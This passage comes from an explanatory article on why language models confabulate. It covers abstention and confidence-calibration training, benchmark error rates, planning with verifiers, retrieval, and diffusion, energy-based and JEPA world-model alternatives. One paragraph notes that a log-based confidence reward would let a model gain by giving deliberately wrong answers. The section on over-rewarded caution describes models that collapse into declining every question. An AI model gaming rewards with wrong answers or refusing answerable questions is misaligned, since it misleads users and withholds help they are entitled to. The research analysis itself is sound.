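|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Imitating correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Imitating, with "I don't know" for questions it always missed | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Reward of 1 if right, −1 otherwise | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
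| Reward of 1, 0 or −1 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The three-level reward reduced wrong answers by 32.6 percentage points and right answers by only 1.1 points, which is a very good trade-off. Rewarding only correctness produced more right answers but more wrong ones too, as expected from Kalai and colleagues' argument. Caution reduced right answers a little more in a second model, Qwen2.5 7B, from 22.7 to 18.6 per cent, while wrong answers fell from 61.4 to 12.9 per cent.

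Even after training, the Llama model was wrong on about 40 per cent of the questions it attempted. On the hardest of the four sets, it answered 8.2 per cent of the questions correctly and 16.0 per cent incorrectly. A model that could accurately estimate its chance of being right would have declined to answer most of that 16.0 per cent.

Another approach is to have the model answer every question and state how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the reward

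c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, and the average reward is then p². An answer with an 80 per cent chance earns 0.64 and one with a 30 per cent chance earns 0.09, so the model still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Not every formula that rewards honest confidence has this property. With a logarithmic term in place of the squared one, an answer with a 50 per cent chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero, which earns 0.

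Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions about a set of paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs it needed. Ordinary training on checked answers gave 63.0 per cent accuracy, with an average gap of 37 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Training with their reward gave 62.1 per cent accuracy and a gap of 3 points. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 21 points with their reward, 46 after ordinary training and 40 before any training, so the closer match between confidence and accuracy only partly carried over to new subjects.

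This training doesn't make wrong answers rarer. The model was still wrong on 37.9 per cent of the original questions, but readers got a useful warning about which answers to distrust. Damani and colleagues left out the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the formula for the remaining probability doesn't strictly apply to their results.

### When caution goes too far

The effect of rewarding a model for abstaining depends on the model and the size of the reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards can significantly reduce wrong answers without severely lowering performance, particularly in larger models.

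If the reward for abstaining is too generous, a model may learn to decline every question, and under GRPO it may not recover. Once every attempt at a question is an abstention, all the rewards are equal, so training no longer pushes the model to answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) is about this kind of collapse. A model that never abstains is also a problem, because training then has no abstentions to reward.

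*KARL* (2026) criticises earlier methods, including TruthRL, for making models refuse too often and lowering their accuracy. One remedy is to adjust the reward for refusing during training. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that use search tools, lowers this reward on questions that the model can probably answer, and lowers it further to help the model recover if it starts to collapse.

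A fixed penalty also limits each trained model to one confidence threshold. A penalty of λ points makes answering worthwhile above a confidence of λ/(1 + λ), so a user who wants a different threshold needs a different model. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) instead trains one model to follow a stated target, as Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests. It reports competitive calibration and little loss of general ability.

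### How often leading models are wrong

AA-Omniscience tests models without search tools on difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1.

The test's published hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026) reported a rate of 86 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model got 57 per cent of the questions right and gave wrong answers to 86 per cent of the rest, so it was wrong on about 37 per cent of all questions, not 86 per cent.

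The next table converts the published figures into shares of all questions. The April and August results are from Artificial Analysis and bb.lv, and from a later edition of the same rankings. The October results are from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which dropped questions that had become too easy, so these results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

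| Model | Results from | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 46% | 20% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | August 2026 | 61% | 24% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in October, and Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score. Which is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Claude Fable 5.1 leads by 9 points if there is no penalty, but with a penalty of 3 points per error, it would score about 2 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 45.

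Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate in October, at 4 per cent, which means it was wrong on fewer than 4 per cent of all questions. But its net score was outside the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

Scores on the test have risen quickly. When it appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the leader, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By September 2026, before the questions changed, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44.

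Google DeepMind (2025) also reported improvement on SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions, with accuracy rising from 54.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. These figures don't separate wrong answers from abstentions. Anthropic published results that make this distinction for Claude Mythos Preview, on a different set of hard questions. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial digest of the model's system card (the safety report that a developer publishes with a model), it was right on 60.1 per cent and unsure on 12.9 per cent, which leaves 27 per cent wrong.

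None of these percentages describes everyday use, because the tests contain unusually hard questions. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* explains that people originally chose that test's questions because they were difficult for GPT-4. On prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations, 0.8 per cent of GPT-5.2's claims were wrong and 5.8 per cent of its responses contained at least one major error, according to Aigazine's report on OpenAI's system card. The second figure is much higher because a response can contain many claims. Another AI model did the grading, so both figures also depend on how many errors it detected.

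OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The test uses conversations in which users had flagged an error by a previous OpenAI model. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in normal use. The selection may also exaggerate the improvement, since a new model has an advantage on questions chosen because older models got them wrong.

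### Do reasoning models do better?

A long chain of thought can't supply a fact that the model never learned. Raising Claude Fable 5.1's reasoning effort from the second-highest setting to the highest increased its accuracy on AA-Omniscience only from 67 to 68 per cent.

Results for older OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the test from which Google made SimpleQA Verified, give a more direct comparison. Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web* lists the shares of questions the models answered correctly and incorrectly. The models abstained on the rest.

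| Model | Reasoning model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 44% | 52% | 4% |
| gpt-5-main | No | 46% | 47% | 7% |
| o3 | Yes | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| gpt-5-thinking | Yes | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | Yes | 22% | 26% | 52% |

Within the GPT-5 family, the large reasoning model gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than the model that answers directly. But o4-mini, also a reasoning model, had the highest error rate in the table. It gave about as many correct answers as gpt-5-thinking-mini but nearly three times as many wrong ones, because it almost never declined to answer.

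## Would a different kind of system avoid these failures?

Training can teach a model to decline a question, but it can't guarantee that a plan will work or supply a birthday that wasn't in its training data. Some researchers therefore want to change the system around the language model, or replace the model altogether. There are plausible reasons to expect each alternative to fail less often, but showing that it confabulates less requires testing it and an ordinary language model on the same questions.

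### Adding a checker

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes keeping the language model and putting it in a loop.

1. The language model reads the problem and proposes a plan.
2. A set of critics examines the plan. Hard critics check whether it is correct. For problems written in PDDL, this can be VAL, the standard verifier. Soft critics judge matters such as style, and a language model can do this part.
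3. If a critic objects, a controller combines the objections into a new prompt. It may say only that the plan is wrong, list every mistake or suggest a repair.
4. The model tries again, until all the hard critics accept the plan or the rounds run out.

With VAL as the critic, success in Blocks World rose to 82 per cent within 15 rounds. In Logistics, a domain about delivering packages, it rose to 70 per cent. GPT-4 alone solved about 34 per cent of the group's Blocks World problems. If every attempt at every problem had an independent 34 per cent chance of success, 15 attempts would solve

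1 − 0.66¹⁵ = 99.8 per cent

of them. The loop did worse than that, so some problems were probably much harder for the model than others, even with feedback. On problems with disguised names, the loop reached only about 10 per cent. The researchers explain that the model had trouble producing plausible plans for VAL to check.

The loop also helped with travel plans, which had to stay within a budget and make practical sense. With the best prompting methods, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a success rate of 0.7 per cent on this test. Adding automatic critics raised that sixfold, but still only to about 4 per cent.

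A sound verifier rejects every invalid plan, so using one to check a language model's plans in a loop can eliminate false answers on formal planning problems. The loop will sometimes return no plan. The plans it does return are guaranteed to be valid only under the verifier's description of the world. If that description omits a locked door, a verifier such as VAL will accept a route through it.

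Kambhampati and colleagues think the checker has to be outside the model. In a graph colouring, connected points must have different colours. GPT-4 was no better at checking these colourings than at producing them. Its score fell when it criticised its own answers, because it rejected correct colourings and ended up with wrong ones. That result may not hold for reasoning models, which catch some of their own mistakes.

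Someone also has to write the verifier. The group suggests that a language model could draft the rules of each domain for an expert to correct. But once the rules exist in PDDL, an ordinary planner can often solve the problem with far less computation. Translating a problem into PDDL can also go wrong, as when GPT-5-mini gave a planner corridors of the wrong length in SokoBench. The loop makes most sense where checking is easy and no good solver exists, as is usual in programming.

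Factual questions are harder, because no set of rules determines when a stranger was born. A verifier for birthdays needs a record of birthdays.

### Looking things up

Search tools provide such records. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system turns the question into a search query, adds the passages it finds to the prompt, and has the model answer from them. The model still writes one token at a time, but it can copy a date from a retrieved passage instead of reconstructing the date from its parameters.

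Web search can make a model much more accurate. In March 2025, OpenAI reported that a version of GPT-4o with web search answered 90 per cent of SimpleQA questions correctly, so it was wrong on at most 10 per cent. Without search, GPT-4o got 44 per cent right and 52 per cent wrong. The two versions may differ in other ways, but none of the training methods in the previous section reduced errors this much while also doubling the number of right answers.

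SimpleQA suits search tools unusually well, since each question has one short answer that its writer found on the web. Legal research is a harder test. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested commercial tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that look up legal documents before they answer. The tools made things up in 17 to 33 per cent of their answers, counting those that cited a real source for something it didn't support. GPT-4 without such a tool did so more often, but the legal tools' error rate was still far too high for a lawyer to rely on them without checking.

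Retrieval reduces confabulation compared with answering the same questions without it, but errors remain because the search may find the wrong document or the model may misread the right one. InstructGPT added unsupported content in 21 per cent of cases even when the prompt contained all the information it needed. The size of the reduction depends on whether the search can find the answer in a form the model can use.

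### Filling in a whole passage at once

Diffusion language models write text differently, starting with an answer that consists entirely of blanks. In each denoising step, the model uses the prompt and the words filled in so far, on both sides of every blank, to compute word probabilities for all the blanks at once. It then fills in some of them, usually those with the most certain predictions, and repeats the process on the fuller text.

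Suppose two blanks should read "New York" 60 per cent of the time and "Los Angeles" 40 per cent. The model gives "New" 0.6 and "Los" 0.4 for the first blank, and "York" 0.6 and "Angeles" 0.4 for the second. If the program draws both words in the same step, neither draw takes account of the other, so it writes "New Angeles" or "Los York" with probability

0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48

Filling in only one blank each time the model runs avoids this, but then the answer takes as many steps as it has tokens. These models get much of their speed from filling several blanks per step.

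Being free to choose the order in which to fill in an answer can help a great deal with puzzles. Ye, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Autoregression*, trained small models on particular puzzles. Their diffusion models solved 100 per cent of the Sudoku puzzles, compared with 20.7 per cent for auto-regressive models, and 91.5 per cent of the Countdown problems, compared with 45.8 per cent. A person solving a Sudoku also starts with the squares that have only one possible digit, and these are seldom in reading order. Order also mattered in the star graph, where models could learn to write the path backwards but not forwards.

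General-purpose diffusion models have not kept this advantage. In *Think First, Diffuse Fast* (March 2026), St Sauver tested LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, against Llama 3.1, an auto-regressive model of the same size. LLaDA solved at most 12 per cent of 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles. St Sauver then had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger auto-regressive model, write a plan of about 100 tokens for each problem, and added the plan to both models' prompts.

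| Test | LLaDA | LLaDA with plan | Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.1 with plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.6% | 87.2% | 82.0% | 87.7% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 37.2% | 50.0% | 45.7% | 47.0% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 35.8% | 41.8% | 43.0% | 49.6% |
| Countdown | 19.1% | 31.2% | 19.1% | 31.2% |

St Sauver's explanation is that a diffusion model has to coordinate the beginning and end of its answer before either exists, and a plan gives every blank the same guide from the first step. The plan's content mattered. On the school mathematics problems, a plan with the wrong strategy lowered accuracy by 16.3 percentage points, while one with altered numbers lowered it by only 1.1. Plans LLaDA wrote for itself had almost no effect, and doubling the number of denoising steps added only 3.7 points.

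The evidence for this explanation is mixed. The diffusion model gained more than Llama on two of the four tests, but it had more room to improve on both. A compressed version of Llama that started at 73.2 per cent on school mathematics gained 7.1 points, which is closer to LLaDA's 11.6. The Countdown row is also odd, because for the percentages to match, two different models must each have solved exactly 49 of the 256 puzzles without a plan and exactly 80 with one. Plans didn't help with Sudoku and lowered accuracy by as much as 5.9 points.

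In the experiment, seeing the whole passage at once did not make LLaDA a good planner. But the result can't show that auto-regressive models plan better in general, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 is far more capable than LLaDA for reasons that have little to do with the order in which they generate text.

### Do diffusion models make up less?

In *Lost in Diffusion*, Guo and Tan (2026) gave diffusion and auto-regressive models the same factual questions. They compared LLaDA with Llama 3, which has a similar design, and Dream with Qwen2.5. The second comparison is more informative because Dream's developers started from Qwen2.5's parameters, so the two models began with the same knowledge.

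Both diffusion models have higher published hallucination rates, with LLaDA at 95.1 per cent against 85.9 for Llama, and Dream at 92.5 against 89.1 for Qwen2.5. These rates exclude questions that a model declined, so the next table converts them into approximate shares of all questions. The last column, from a separate test, gives the share of questions about invented things that the model answered as if those things existed.

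| Model | Type | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accepted invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Auto-regressive | 10% | 61% | 29% | 73% |
| LLaDA 8B | Diffusion | 4% | 75% | 21% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Auto-regressive | 9% | 73% | 18% | 94% |
| Dream 7B | Diffusion | 6% | 68% | 27% | 99% |

LLaDA declined fewer questions than Llama, but it gave fewer right answers and more wrong ones, and it accepted more invented things. Dream gave fewer wrong answers than Qwen2.5, but only because it declined more questions, and it also gave fewer right answers. All the error rates are high because these are small models without chat training. Converting Qwen2.5 into a diffusion model also changed its parameters, so some of the difference between Dream and Qwen2.5 may come from lost knowledge.

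One likely cause is that these models can't change a word once they have filled it in. If an early choice is wrong, every later word has to fit it, so errors can build up as they do in auto-regressive models. Filling in words out of order can also create new problems. A diffusion model may put a number or a programming term near the end of an answer and then write text that leads to it, so that an answer about a person turns into a mathematics lesson. Guo and Tan's annotators found this in 58 per cent of the faulty Dream outputs they examined. More denoising steps improved Dream's long answers but not those of LLaDA, which mostly filled in its text from left to right anyway. Newer diffusion models can edit words they have already written, but Guo and Tan did not test these.

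Results for image captions are less negative. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured the share of objects in captions that were missing from the picture. The diffusion model Dream-VL had the lowest rate of all the models tested, at 11.7 per cent. But the rate for another diffusion model, Dimple, fell from 19.6 to 16.2 per cent when it wrote in auto-regressive style. Diffusion may therefore suit some systems, but it has not been a general remedy for made-up content.

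### Scoring whole answers

An energy-based model gives a whole answer a score, called its energy, and the system searches for an answer with low energy. In principle, the system can reject a draft because its last sentence contradicts its first, which a model can't do if it commits to the first sentence before writing the last.

The search is the difficult part. There are too many possible texts to score, and a small change to a sentence can turn it into nonsense. Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, therefore used a language model to write the drafts. They defined

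new probability of a text ∝ language model's probability × e^(−energy)

Suppose the language model writes three drafts with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their energies are 2, 0 and 1. After rescaling, the probabilities are about 15, 68 and 17 per cent, so the second draft is the most likely. The researchers trained the energy function to distinguish human text from the language model's own. The combined system predicted real text better than the language model did, and people preferred its writing.

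This is the same formula as for the ideal result of human feedback training, with the negative of the energy replacing the reward divided by β. It therefore has the same weakness, since no amount of search helps if a true birthday and an invented one have the same energy.

One possible advantage of an energy function is that its scores don't have to add up to a fixed total. If every candidate date scores badly, the system can decline to answer. A language model's probabilities must add up to 1, so if the only candidates are dates, some date has to look likely. The model can still get the same effect as an energy function by giving most of its probability to "I don't know".

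*Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2025) puts the search inside the model. For each token, the system starts from a random guess and improves it in several steps by lowering its energy, so it can take more steps on a difficult token. Extra computation improved its results on language tasks by 29 per cent more than it improved an ordinary transformer's. But the system still writes one token after another, so it is auto-regressive by the definition used here. Neither study tested whether using energy made the systems invent fewer facts.

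### Predicting the results of actions

LeCun's own design combines a score of this kind with a world model, which predicts how an action will change a situation. The system converts a camera image into a list of numbers, s₀, and for each possible action a it predicts the next list:

sₜ₊₁ = prediction(sₜ, aₜ)

The system simulates many sequences of actions this way and chooses the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. Then it carries out the first action, measures the real result and searches again. When LeCun talks about planning, he usually means this demanding kind of deliberation.

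The world model is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts the list of numbers that an encoder network will compute from the next image, rather than the image itself. To predict an image of a tree in detail, a model would have to predict every leaf, and most of that detail is unpredictable and irrelevant. The encoder can leave out the leaves and keep the position of the trunk.

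Training a JEPA is delicate because the encoder can give every image the same numbers. Every prediction is then perfect, but the model has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse and add a term to the training objective to prevent it. French Tech Journal's *V-JEPA 2.1* describes building these systems as "notoriously fragile".

LeCun's argument about accumulating errors also applies to this design. When the system predicts the results of ten actions in a row, each predicted state is the input for the next prediction, just as each generated token is for a language model. Observing the real world after every action limits the accumulated error, much as running its code helps an AI agent. A paper from October 2026 explains why simple next-step prediction with a JEPA fails for robot control, according to French Tech Journal (2026).

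### Robots and AMI Labs

The best evidence for LeCun's design comes from robots. In June 2025, Meta reported that V-JEPA 2, trained on video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, could control robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data. It picked up unfamiliar objects and put them in the right place in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts. For these tasks, the researchers gave it pictures of the intermediate stages as well as the final one, so people had done part of the planning.

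*RoboJEPA* (2026) removed that help and showed the robot only a picture of the finished task. The researchers tested models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on grasping an object, lifting it, and moving it to another place. Success generally rose with model size and fell as the tasks became more complex. The system plans physical actions without a language model, as LeCun said was possible, but its tasks require far fewer actions than the hundreds in GPT-5's plans for puzzles.

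Language models can now do some of this work too. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) describes AMP1, a system in which Claude Opus 5.5 controls a robot arm by writing Python code. The model put a banana in a bowl in eight turns. It computed the banana's shape from sensor data, previewed each movement, and checked the result in new images. One successful episode is little evidence of reliability, but here an auto-regressive model controls a loop of predicting, acting and checking that resembles LeCun's.

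LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs to develop world models. In March 2026, LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* reported that the company had raised $1.03 billion without a product or a research result in its own name. Six months later, co-founder Michael Rabbat said AMI Labs was still in the research phase and had no plans to announce products or a timetable, according to Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas*.

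Balestriero and LeCun, researchers at the company, have since trained a JEPA with 109 million parameters to give similar numbers to different descriptions of the same picture (*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, 2026). They then measured how well its organisation of texts matched an image model's organisation of the corresponding pictures. For each of 1,024 text-picture pairs, they counted how many of the text's ten nearest neighbours matched those of the picture. The overlap was 18.4 per cent for the JEPA and 15.4 per cent for Qwen2.5-72B, a language model about 660 times as large.

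Next-token prediction also needed 42 times as many training examples to match a small JEPA trained on the same collection of texts. This supports LeCun's view that next-token prediction is an inefficient way to learn how the visible world is organised. However, even the best overlap is fewer than two neighbours in ten. Two of the three descriptions of each picture also came from a captioning system built on Llama 3, so the JEPA's training depended on the output of an auto-regressive language model.

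The study doesn't test confabulation, because the JEPA in this comparison turns text into numbers and doesn't answer questions. The robot experiments don't measure it either, since a robot that drops a cup has failed at a task without stating anything false. A system called a "world model" doesn't necessarily use a different method. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), for example, is a world model that is partly auto-regressive.

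A world model might make up less about physical events, because it can compare its predictions with what happens next. That wouldn't help with people's birthdays, which nobody can predict from video. It would have to learn the dates from text or look them up, and when it lacked a date, it would have to guess or decline to answer, as a language model does.

*AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* (Financial Express) reports that LeCun considers made-up content especially dangerous in healthcare, and that the digital health company Nabla is one of AMI Labs' first partners. Testing an AMI system and a language model with search tools on the same medical questions would show whether LeCun's design makes up less content.
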